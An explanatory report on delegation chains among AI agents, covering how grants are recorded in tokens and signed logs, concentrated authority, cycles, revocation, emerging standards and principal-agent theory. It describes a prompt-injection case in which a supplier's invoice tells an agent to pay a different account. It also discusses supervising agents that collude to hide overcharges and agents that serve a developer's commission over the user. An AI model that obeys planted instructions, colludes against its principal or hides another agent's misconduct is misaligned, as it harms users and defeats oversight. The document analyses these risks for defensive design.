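# Delegation chains among AI agents and institutions: recording them, measuring concentrated authority, finding cycles and revoking grants

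## Delegation as a graph, and three ways it can fail

A party delegates when it lets another party act with its authority. For example, a company director authorises a lawyer to sign a contract, or a computer user lets a program read a mailbox. The receiver can often pass some of that authority on to others, who may do the same. The parties and the grants between them form a network, or graph, which can grow large without anyone having designed it.

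Several fields study such networks. Economists work on the principal-agent problem, which arises because someone who acts for another may have their own motives. Computer security researchers study who can access a given file or account. Political scientists and computer scientists study liquid democracy, a form of voting in which members may vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who may delegate it again. These questions now arise together in systems of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan tasks and call other software to carry them out. Many agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, some of which belong to other organisations.

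### A running example

Suppose a user, U, runs a small firm with help from four AI agents. U authorises agent A to arrange travel and agent B to handle suppliers' invoices. A and B both delegate to C, a specialist agent that compares prices, checks bills and places orders. C authorises a payment agent, D, to send money from the firm's account. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for withdrawing grants between agents, analyses a graph of the same shape.

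A delegation edge is one recorded grant of authority from a giver to a receiver, with its scope, conditions and expiry. The example has five edges, drawn as arrows from giver to receiver: U → A, U → B, A → C, B → C and C → D. The giver is called the principal because someone else uses its authority, and the receiver is called the delegate. One agent can be both, as C is a delegate of A and B and the principal of D. A delegation chain is a sequence of edges in which each receiver is the next giver, so two chains lead from U to D, one through A and one through B. The delegation graph consists of all the parties and edges at a given time.

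U is the root of this graph because U's authority over the firm's money does not come from any other party in it. Liu and colleagues treat an agent as authorised if at least one chain of valid edges connects it to a root. This policy is common, but a firm might instead require both A and B to approve before C does anything, and then the loss of either edge would stop C.

The scope of a delegation is the set of actions and resources it covers, such as booking trains and hotels for up to €2,000 until Friday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes scope from identity. Identity establishes who acts on whose behalf, while delegation limits what they may do, and the survey treats both as necessary. Scope should shrink, or at least not grow, as authority moves along a chain. Under this rule, called attenuation, a delegate can pass on no more authority than it received.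 *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes the rule in its framework for authorising agents.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems of many agents, defines attenuation as a set of comparisons. A delegate's permissions and scope must lie within the giver's, its budget must not exceed what the giver has left, and its grant must not outlast the giver's. If A holds €2,000 and has already promised €1,500 to a hotel agent, it can give C at most €500. If C needs more, the extra must come as a new grant from someone with enough budget left. Scopes are harder to compare than money or dates, because a computer cannot tell that one customer's file is narrower than all support records until somebody defines how the two relate.

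### Votes, permissions and tasks

The same drawing of arrows can describe quite different things, depending on what the giver hands over.

A delegated vote is transferred authority, meaning authority that leaves the giver while the delegation is in use. *Delegative Democracy* (Ford, 2002), an early statement of the idea behind liquid democracy, describes a system of individually chosen vote transfers. If the five parties were members of an association with one vote each, U could no longer choose both A and B. If U chooses A, A and B choose C, C chooses D, and only D turns up, D casts five votes. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the voter at the end of a chain votes on behalf of everyone on it.

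*Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's nominal weight as one plus the number of parties whose delegations lead to it, directly or through others. D's nominal weight is five and C's is four. These are the most votes each could cast. They may cast fewer because the delegations in the paper are suspendible, meaning that each applies only when the giver does not act directly. If C decides to vote, C casts four votes and D casts one. Delegation can concentrate votes in one member, but the members never cast more than five in total.

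Software permissions mostly multiply when they are delegated, because the giver keeps the authority that the receiver gains. When U's right to pay from the firm's account passes down to A, B, C and D, U can still pay, so five parties can now do what one could do before. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) calls this a grant and uses "transfer" only for delegation in which the giver temporarily loses the right. *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* (2010) calls the two kinds monotonic and non-monotonic delegation.

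*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring who can do what in agent software, treats authority as a capacity rather than a share of a fixed total, so copying it to a second agent takes nothing away from the first. If C and D can each pay a bill alone, the firm has two places where a wrong payment can start. If C may only request payments and D may only approve them, a payment needs both, which gives the firm a check with the same number of agents.

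Transferring a right can also, over time, have the same effect as copying it. Wang and colleagues describe a company where two different treasurers must handle every cheque, one to prepare it and one to approve it. Alice, a treasurer, transfers her role to Bob, a clerk. Bob prepares a cheque, then Alice takes the role back and approves it. They never held Alice's role at the same time. The records show two people, as the rule requires, but both acted on the authority of one treasurer.

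Delegating a task is different again, because it passes on a job, and authority may or may not go with it. C can ask D to work out what the firm owes a supplier without giving D access to the bank account, but D needs that access to pay the supplier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for cases in which responsibility and authority accompany the work, as opposed to merely splitting a job into parts. Working systems are often vaguer about what authority comes with a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who tells an agent to summarise and send a report has stated a goal, and the agent must infer which files, recipients and time limits go with it. Permission can also outlast the task, as when D's access to the account runs until Friday although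 D paid the last bill on Tuesday.

### Where authority came from and where information came from

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the graph of authority, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the graph of information, which records where content came from and where it can flow. The two graphs can be very different for the same piece of work.

Suppose a supplier emails U's firm an invoice that tells whoever reads it to pay a different bank account, and C reads it. The supplier is not in the authority graph, since nobody has authorised it to do anything. In the information graph, it has an arrow to C, and C has one to D. If C follows the invoice and instructs D to pay that account, D receives an order from its proper principal, with valid credentials, and sends the money. Every edge in the authority graph was valid, yet an outsider's text determined how the firm's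 authority was used. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them for someone who has none.

Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to consult both graphs when an agent calls a tool, to check whether D may make this payment and whether the text that prompted it came from a source allowed to prompt payments. Scope limits, concentration, cycles and withdrawal belong to the authority graph. The information graph also affects how much damage is possible, because a planted instruction can do the most damage when it reaches an agent through which a lot of authority runs.

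### Three failures

Authority can become concentrated in one agent without anyone intending it. A chose C because C is good at comparing prices, and B chose C because C is good at reading bills. Together these choices send most of the firm's work through C, so whoever takes control of C gains a hold on all of that work. Attenuation does not prevent this. Suppose U lets A add names to the list of approved suppliers and lets B approve invoices, keeping the two rights apart so that no single agent can invent a supplier and then approve its bill. If A and B each pass their right to C, neither passes on more than it received, but C now holds both rights, which neither A nor B ever did. When votes are delegated, the same kind of concentration leaves one delegate deciding for a great many people, which *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) calls over-delegation. The makers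 of LiquidFeedback, a voting platform with delegation, reply that members can always take their votes back. According to the Association for Interactive Democracy's *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback* (2012), any member of a chain can break it and remove many votes from the final delegate at once. In the five-member association, A could take away two of D's five votes, its own and U's, which is a real constraint on D as long as A is paying attention.

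A cycle forms when a chain of delegations leads back to a party already on it. Suppose D receives a bill that it cannot match to any order and authorises C to settle the matter, so that authority runs from C to D and back to C. If they are delegating a task, C and D may keep returning it to each other while the bill goes unpaid. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this kind of oscillation between barely qualified delegates. If they are delegating votes and none of the five members votes directly, none of the five votes is cast. Yet Brill and colleagues point out that if anyone in the loop votes directly, that vote carries the loop's whole weight, and that members who trust each other may form loops on purpose. A loop of permissions gives C nothing new, since D can return at most what C gave it, but it can hide a loss of authority. If A and B both withdraw their grants, C and D still have edges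 from each other, and software that checks only for an incoming edge will let both carry on although no chain from U reaches either. The permission systems on which Ibrahim and Li build require a graph without cycles, so somebody has to check that there are none.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a delegation before it expires, can remove too much authority or too little. Suppose A revokes its grant to C. C should lose the travel budget but keep working on invoices for B, and D should go on paying them. Software that cuts off everything downstream of the revoked edge stops both agents. This is over-revocation, which removes authority from parties who should keep it. Suppose instead that B is not involved and D belongs to another company. When A revokes its grant, C and D should both stop, but a system with access only to its own company's records will stop C and miss D. This is under-revocation,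 which leaves authority with parties who should lose it. Liu and colleagues class over-revocation as a failure of availability and under-revocation as a failure of security. Even when the system correctly decides who should stop, the notice takes time to reach them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* allows for tasks that are disconnected when the notice goes out, and *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) allows for effects already on their way, such as a payment that D queued a minute earlier.

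### Kinds of evidence

Research on these failures uses several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can establish. Proofs, common in work on liquid democracy, establish what must happen in a model. Brill and colleagues, for example, derive conditions under which voters form cycles, but the result holds only under their assumptions about how voters choose. Specifications and prototypes, such as the one Liu and colleagues built, can show that a rule is workable and gives the right answer on test graphs, but not how often such graphs occur in use. Audits like that of Chen and colleagues establish what a released program permits, even if no one ever does it. Controlled experiments, such as the laboratory voting in *Transitive Delegation in Social Networks*, can isolate a cause, but usually with small groups and modest stakes. Observation of working systems involves real stakes but seldom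 shows why a pattern arose. Much of it comes from voting platforms and from organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Delegation in these systems transfers authority, so findings about concentrated votes do not apply directly to agents that hold copied permissions.

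## How delegations between agents are recorded

Finding a cycle, or an agent that holds too much authority, requires records of who delegated what to whom. If agents A, C and D belong to three companies, each company logs only what passes through its own systems, so nobody has the whole graph.

### What a record of one edge contains

In November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, listed what every grant of authority to an agent should record. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, these are who the agent represents, who made the grant, who will act, what the agent may do and within what limits, whether it must act jointly with others, how long the grant is valid, and whether the agent may delegate further. For the edge A → C, the record might show that A, acting for U, lets C book hotels for up to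 €500 until Friday, and that C may pass this on once, to a payment agent. The record should also state the purpose, such as U's trip to Lyon, and carry A's signature.

Recording a delegation's purpose helps to catch permissions that outlast their task. Bucci calls this problem "ghost execution" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, and attributes it to checks that ignore the state of the task.

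Bucci argues that forbidding further delegation backfires. If C needs help and cannot pass on a narrower grant, it may share its own credentials with D. D's actions then appear under C's name, and the edge C → D is missing from the record.

A signature lets outsiders check who made the grant and whether anyone has altered it. This protection depends on what the signature covers. Bucci describes a deployed system that signed the permission and the request made under it as two separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. The remedy was to cover both documents with a single signature.

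### The chain inside a token

The most established method puts the chain in a token, a small signed file that a program presents when it requests access. OAuth, the standard behind most screens where users decide whether an app may read their calendar, uses tokens so that the app never needs the user's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body that maintains OAuth, extended it to services that call other services in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020). An agent sends the token it received to an authorisation server, proves its own identity and gets back a new token for the next service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

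Suppose U authorises A, A passes the job to C, C passes it to D, and D asks the bank to pay a hotel. If the server notes every exchange, D's token for the bank looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "U",
  "act": {
    "sub": "D",
    "act": {
      "sub": "C",
      "act": { "sub": "A" }
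    }
  }
}
```

The first four fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the expiry time in seconds since 1970, and the scope. The top-level "sub" identifies the party the agents act for. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, D, and the earlier actors are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest.

When the bank decides whether to pay, the IETF standard requires it to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. The standard describes earlier actors as "informational only". The bank can therefore refuse because D is not an approved payment agent, but under the standard it cannot refuse because it distrusts C. The names of A and C do not prevent the payment, but an investigator can use them afterwards.

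The nested entries also contain only identities, not limits. The standard leaves expiry times out of them, and its scope field applies to the whole token. If U allowed A €2,000 and A allowed C €500, the token does not show who lowered the limit. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose adding an ordered list of delegation records to the token to fill this gap. They also object that the authorisation server writes the chain alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the agents that delegated. A server could leave C out, and the bank could not tell. Some tokens have no chain because the standard also allows impersonation, in which an agent obtains a token for U that does not mention the agent.

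Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, suggest rules for building and checking these chains. Each job gets an identifier that every later token carries. The chain can rely on the server's record, or each agent can sign its own step so that an auditor can later confirm that C took part. The firm also chooses whether the recipient sees the whole chain, a selection from it, or only the current actor. They give a bank's payment pipeline as an example of showing only the current actor. Hiding earlier agents protects privacy, but the recipient then cannot apply rules about them.

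### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With token exchange, A has to contact the server whenever it needs a narrower token for C. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let A narrow the token without contacting the server.

The issuer holds a secret key, k, and uses it with the token's identifier to compute a tag, t₀ = HMAC(k, id). Anyone with the key can compute HMAC, but nobody can feasibly reverse it. A receives the token with t₀, adds the restriction "at most €500" and computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most €500"). It sends C the token, the restriction and t₁, but keeps t₀ to itself. C can then add "hotels only" by computing t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "hotels only"). A service that holds k starts from the identifier, repeats the calculation for each listed restriction and checks that the result is t₂. C cannot remove A's restriction, because that would require t₀, which C cannot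 work out from t₁. Attenuation therefore holds even if nobody is supervising A and C.

Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding a secret that would also let it create new ones. Its restrictions are rules in Datalog, a logic language. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a proposal by Sunil Prakash that uses Biscuit for chains of several agents and binds their identities into the token. In Prakash's tests, a check took 0.049 milliseconds and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers systems that choose a token's initial scope by matching permissions to the meaning of the task. A poor match gives the whole chain too much authority, and the cryptography can't correct this because it only stops a grant from growing.

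A plain Macaroon lists the restrictions on a token but not who added them, whereas a nested "act" field lists the agents without their restrictions. The Macaroon's issuer also does not learn when A passes the token on, so it cannot keep an up-to-date list of delegations.

Tokens that share a budget can also allow more spending than the budget permits. If A has €500 left, it can give C and a hotel agent one token each, both capped at €500. Each token is within A's limit, but together they allow €1,000 of spending unless the bank keeps a running total across both.

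### Edges signed one at a time

A system can instead store each edge as a separate signed document and assemble the graph from these documents, as VERA does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common building blocks. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner creates from a cryptographic key, without a central registrar. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. With these, A could sign a statement that C may book hotels, and a company that has never dealt with A could check the signature. The paper argues that central registration suits agents badly because operators can copy and retire them very quickly on platforms that share no registrar.

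In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US federal agencies, a central service signs a record of every delegation. Each record contains the giver, the receiver, the scope, the intent in words, the policies that apply, an expiry time, a signature and a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. To find out who authorised D's payment, an investigator starts from D's record and follows the hashes back to U, with one lookup for each step. Each record contains the hash of an earlier one, so the records cannot form a loop even when the agents do. If D delegates back to C, for example, a new record lists C as the receiver for a second time.

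Once someone has collected the edges and matched the names, they can see C's two principals even if C has never made a payment. But the collection may be incomplete. Bucci warns that part of the record can disappear when short-lived agents shut down. An authorised agent may also bring in a tool or another program that its principal never approved, which Bucci calls a "shadow delegate". It has no more power than the agent that brought it in, but only that agent appears in the log. Companies may also use the same word for different things in their records. If A's company counts invoices as "travel records" and C's does not, a reader can misunderstand an edge that is intact and correctly signed.

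### A shared graph queried at decision time

Ibrahim and Li store the edges in one database, as rows such as "U delegates to A until 17:00". Their design runs on OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, Google's permission system. When D tries to open a folder, the software that guards the folder checks D's permission against the rows that exist at that moment. D gets access if a chain of valid edges leads to it from a person who may open the folder and D has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that, in their model, no agent gets access without meeting both conditions.

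They distinguish six types of delegation:

- Full delegation lets the agent do whatever the giver can do.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as on the office network.
- Temporal delegation applies only for a set time.
- Depth-bounded delegation can travel at most K further steps, so K = 0 forbids the receiver from delegating at all.
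- Group delegation needs several parties to approve, for example two out of three.

The core design does not include depth limits or group approval. A firm can add a small depth limit by defining a separate relation for each permitted step. Group approval is harder because the query language has no general way to count, so a trusted program has to check the approvals first and add the edge only if there are enough. If U wants both A and B to approve before C acts, the graph will contain the resulting edge, but the evidence that A and B agreed will be stored elsewhere.

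Edges in this design can point to agents but never back to people. Ibrahim and Li present this rule as a way to avoid loops, and it does rule out any loop through U. But agents C and D can still delegate to each other, so the underlying permission engine has to handle that case.

The speed tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 rows, adding agents raised the median time for a check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower. The test chains had only a few steps, so the speed of checks on longer chains is unknown. The design also assumes one central system that everyone trusts, which suits a single company better than a chain of agents from several companies.

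### What each kind of record makes visible

Suppose D makes two payments, one to a hotel for A and one to a supplier for B. The bank receives one token listing D, C and A and another listing D, C and B. Each token shows one full path, but someone has to compare the two to see that C serves both A and B. The job identifier that Prasad and colleagues propose does not link the payments, because the payments belong to different jobs. Even within one job, they leave auditors to piece together branches from separate tokens. If the tokens show only the current actor, the bank cannot discover C's position.

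Tokens show only some cycles. If a request has gone from C to D and back to C, its token may list C twice, but if C and D have granted each other permissions and not used them, no token shows the loop. A repeated name can also be harmless, because an agent that exchanges its own token twice, perhaps to narrow it, may appear twice.

A shared graph contains the loop and C's two principals from the start, and so does a complete collection of signed edges. However, the shared graph doesn't record the path that a particular request took. If chains lead to C through both A and B, a query confirms that C is authorised but doesn't show whose job C was doing, which a token would show. An organisation that wants both to find concentrated authority and to trace individual payments therefore needs two sets of records, one of standing permissions and one of the path behind each request.

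### Prototype tests and a system in use

Patil has tested *SentinelAgent* more thoroughly than most such designs. It aims to guarantee seven properties, of which six are fixed rules:

- Every delegation obeys attenuation.
- Policies attached to the original grant stay attached at every step.
- An investigator can rebuild the chain behind any action.
- A violation can cause only a limited number of further actions before the system contains it.
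- An agent can make only the calls on a list derived from its scope.
- An agent can return only permitted types of output.

Patil wrote these rules into a formal model and used a program to visit every state the model could reach, 2,744,789 in the largest version. None broke a rule. This is strong evidence for the design, but Patil notes that the guarantees depend on a correct implementation. A mistake in the code that signs the records would not show up in the model.

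The check on the seventh property, that every subtask still serves the user's original intent, is probabilistic. A small language model compares the description of the subtask with the original request and looks for contradictions. Before tuning, it detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After Patil tuned it on 190 examples of government delegations, it detected 88.3%, measured on examples held back from each round of training. In a separate stress test, it detected only 3 of 23 carefully reworded attacks (13%). When Patil combined the intent check with the limits on calls and outputs, the system caught all 150 attacks in a set of 516 scenarios and raised no false alarms. With 150 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The intent check is the weakest of the three, and it is the only one that can stop an attack that uses only permitted calls and returns only permitted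 types of output.

Tests like these cannot show how long chains become in ordinary use, how often two principals unknowingly share a delegate, or whether busy staff define scopes narrowly. They also cannot show whether agents would send every request through the service that keeps the records.

There is much less evidence from working systems. Tallam reports three failures in one company's AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the platform failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently continued with access that was not limited to that workspace. In another, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace with its restrictions in place when they had never taken effect, so the log showed a delegation that did not exist. In the third, agents could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software they were running. Tallam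 acknowledges that three cases from one platform do not prove a general theory, and they don't show how often such failures occur. They do establish that a record can look correct and still be wrong, which none of the prototype tests was designed to detect.

Many delegations leave no record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has found people oversharing their credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A service that receives a user's password from an agent has no way to detect the agent, so it cannot record the delegation.

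### Standards in December 2026

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to one another through Agent2Agent (A2A). *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* says that these protocols standardise broad permission scopes and how the two ends of a connection identify themselves. Neither protocol records a delegation in the detail that Eichholtzer described.

Most work on the missing parts is taking place at the IETF, which gave its OAuth group a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly includes agents acting for users. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (IETF, 2026) reports that people had submitted several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation by July, and that no standard yet defines a portable audit trail for delegation. It is itself one of these drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and Flanagan points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization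 Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion in the group does not make a proposal a standard. The proposals by Prasad et al. and by Liu, Zhu et al. are both such drafts.

In May, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argued in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit logs often capture isolated events and do not consistently show who delegated to whom. By September, WIMSE, an IETF group on the identity of software services, had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as a basis for its own work. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included a session on tracing delegation between agents.

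The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in to websites, has published a paper on identity for agents. OIDC-A, a draft extension of that standard, includes delegation chains. No protocol of this kind is yet in general use between companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon stopped Meta's agent from buying on its site, complaining that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Amazon now requires agents to add a line of text to their requests, which any program could imitate or leave out.

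In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and colleagues (2026). The principles call for agents to have their own identities and minimal, temporary access, and for logs that an agent cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. Eichholtzer rated governments' ability to authenticate a person who approves an agent's action as strong, but rated the means of confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

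## What principal-agent theory says about long chains

A complete record of delegations could prove that D had permission to pay a bill, but not that U would have wanted it paid. Political scientists use the term agency loss for the gap between what the principal would have chosen and what the delegate does. (In economics and law, an "agent" is any delegate, human or otherwise.)

The classic cause of agency loss is a delegate that knows more than the principal and wants something different. Suppose A can compare every hotel in Lyon but U cannot, and A's developer earns a commission from one hotel chain. A books a room with that chain for €180. The bill looks reasonable to U, who cannot tell that a similar room nearby cost €120. Economists distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard. In adverse selection, a principal picks the wrong delegate because candidates know their own faults better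 than the principal does. In moral hazard, a delegate behaves badly after being chosen because the principal cannot watch it. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) counts as agency costs what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends on guaranteeing its good conduct, and the loss that remains despite both.

Loss can also occur without a conflict of motives, because instructions are never complete. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) says that computer science and law both recognise this problem of under-specification. The problem recurs at every link in a chain. A has to guess what U meant by "somewhere central", and C, which has never dealt with U, has to guess what A meant by its version of the request.

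### One principal per link

Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, describes parliamentary government as a chain of delegation with four links. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister, the prime minister to the ministers who run departments, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, since each delegate answers to a principal who can reward or punish it.

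In Strøm's ideal version of parliamentary democracy, every delegate has exactly one principal. If the tax office loses a million records, its officials answer to the finance minister, who answers to the prime minister. Nobody can excuse the failure by citing conflicting orders from another principal, and at every link one party clearly has the power to act. An American federal agency, by contrast, takes direction from both the president and Congress, so it can sometimes play one off against the other, and voters may struggle to tell whom to blame.

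A clear line of accountability can still be weak. Strøm considers parliamentary systems good at choosing the right people but less reliable at preventing misconduct afterwards, and lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among their drawbacks. Voters cannot dismiss a civil servant, so they depend on a minister who may not notice the problem and a parliament that may not want to embarrass its own government. U depends on A in the same way, and if A never looks at what C does, U may not find out that D is paying the wrong bills.

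### Two principals, one delegate

C answers to both A and B, so the firm's graph already departs from Strøm's ideal. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) model this situation as several principals separately offering rewards to the same delegate, whose action affects them all. They proved that the principals together pay as little as possible for the action they get, but it is generally not the action they would have chosen by working together. The exception is when the principals, working together, could have obtained their ideal action without paying extra for being unable to watch the delegate.

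Something similar can happen without any payments, even when A and B both serve U faithfully. Suppose C can finish only one job before noon. A late travel booking would cost U €50 and a late invoice €200. A is responsible only for travel and marks its request urgent, so B marks the invoice urgent too. C can't tell from the labels which job matters more and picks at random, which costs U €125 on average. If A and B had compared the costs, C would have done the invoice first and U would have lost only €50.

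Even A, which has only one incoming edge, may have several principals in practice. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may pursue alongside its user's. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the companies that train and host the model and those that supply its tools, and contrasts this arrangement with agency law, which treats each link as a relationship between two parties. The records described earlier would omit these influences because they are not grants of authority. For example, the hotel chain's commission affected A's choice of room, but the only edge into A comes from U.

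### Real authority follows information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to choose a supplier but know nothing about suppliers. If a well-informed subordinate recommends one, the manager will usually agree, provided their interests are close enough that agreeing is better for the manager than choosing blindly or doing nothing.

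In the model, the manager learns enough to choose independently with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed manager makes the decision. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the subordinate's choice prevails.

This allows real authority to concentrate in a delegation graph that looks flat. Suppose U replaces the chain with ten purchasing agents and authorises each one directly to spend up to €1,000. They have equal formal authority, and none can delegate. But all ten consult the same price-comparison service and follow its advice unless they have done their own research. If they do their own research for 20% of purchases and the service has a recommendation for 90% of the rest, the service determines 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of what the firm buys. The service has no authority to buy anything, so it may not appear in the delegation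 graph, but it would appear in a graph of information flow, with an arrow to each of the ten agents.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority towards subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and having more than one superior. Systems of AI agents can easily meet all three. One person may supervise dozens of agents that act within seconds, and if C answers to both A and B, each may assume that the other is checking it. More checking has a drawback in the model, because a subordinate whose proposals the manager often overrules puts less effort into finding good ones. This prediction assumes that the subordinate cares whether its proposals are adopted, which is doubtful for a language model.

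### Supervisors who collude

A principal that cannot watch a delegate may appoint a supervisor to do it. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied what happens when the supervisor and the delegate collude against the principal. In his model, the supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the delegate's circumstances, which it can hide but not forge.

Suppose C supervises D, which buys printing for the firm. D's operator finds a printer that charges €400, but bills the firm €500 and keeps the difference. C has the printer's price list. D's operator would pay C's operator up to €100 to keep quiet, so the firm has to make reporting the overcharge worth at least €100 to C's operator. Tirole shows that a principal can do no better than to set rewards that make collusion unprofitable, but that this costs more than supervision would if the supervisor and agent could not collude.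 The firm could also reduce the amount the operators have to share, for example by capping the price it pays for printing.

Tirole's result bears on how Tomašev and colleagues propose to monitor chains of AI agents. A would monitor C's ability to monitor D, rather than watch D directly, using reports that C signs and perhaps an outside body's certificate that C's methods are sound. Signing the reports doesn't remove any reason C has to hide what D did.

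Supervision can also fail without bribery. If C and D run on the same model, C may overlook D's mistakes because it would have made them itself. Tomašev and colleagues list collusion and dependence on a few underlying models as separate threats. They need different remedies, since rewarding a supervisor for honesty does not help it catch mistakes it cannot recognise.

### How losses accumulate

Suppose a request passes through five links, each of which preserves U's intent with probability 0.95. If the links fail independently and nobody repairs a failure later in the chain, U's intent survives all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten links, the probability falls to about 0.60. For the five-link chain to reach 0.95, each link would have to preserve intent about 99% of the time. The per-link probability of 0.95 is an illustration, and the true figure would vary with the task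 and the agents.

Independence is a strong assumption. If each link succeeds 95% of the time but failures may be related, the probability that all five links succeed can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95.

The upper end applies when every link fails on the same 5% of requests and the other 95% get through intact. For example, if U's firm has two offices, "a hotel near the office" is ambiguous, and five copies of one model may all misread it. At the lower end, each link spoils a different 5% of requests, so together they spoil 25%. This would happen if a mistake at one link made later agents careful enough to avoid another, even though they couldn't undo the first.

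For a given failure rate at each link, a single chain is therefore more reliable when its links share weaknesses than when they fail independently. Shared weaknesses do harm when a firm runs a hundred chains on the same model, because one kind of request can then make all of them fail at once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a lack of diversity among delegates could lead to cascading failures for this reason.

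Correcting errors can matter more than either kind of dependence. If D asks U to confirm any payment that looks odd, and this corrects half of the requests that went wrong, the figure for the independent chain rises from 0.77 to about 0.89. An attacker who wants to misdirect a payment lowers the figure, because they will look for the weakest link.

### Subagents in law

Lawyers have long had rules for human chains of delegation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty.

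Section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to that principal. An agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint one. If A were a human travel manager who engaged a clerk, C, as a subagent, A would answer to U for C's mistakes. Even in this simple chain, C would legally have two principals and owe duties to both, but U's instructions would take priority if they conflicted with A's. If A merely recruited C on U's behalf, C would be A's fellow agent, and A would not answer for C simply because A did the hiring.

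Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes her description of such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency requires two persons who consent to the relationship, and the agent must be able to pay for losses it causes. Software has neither legal capacity nor assets. Kleinberger had already written in a 2011 textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), McCullagh also regards "AI agent" as a technological label.

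If DeMott is right, section 3.15 does not apply to the chain from U to D. C would be a tool that owes U no loyalty, and A could not be responsible for C. A court would have to look to U and the companies that built or operate the software, under other law such as contract, negligence and product liability.

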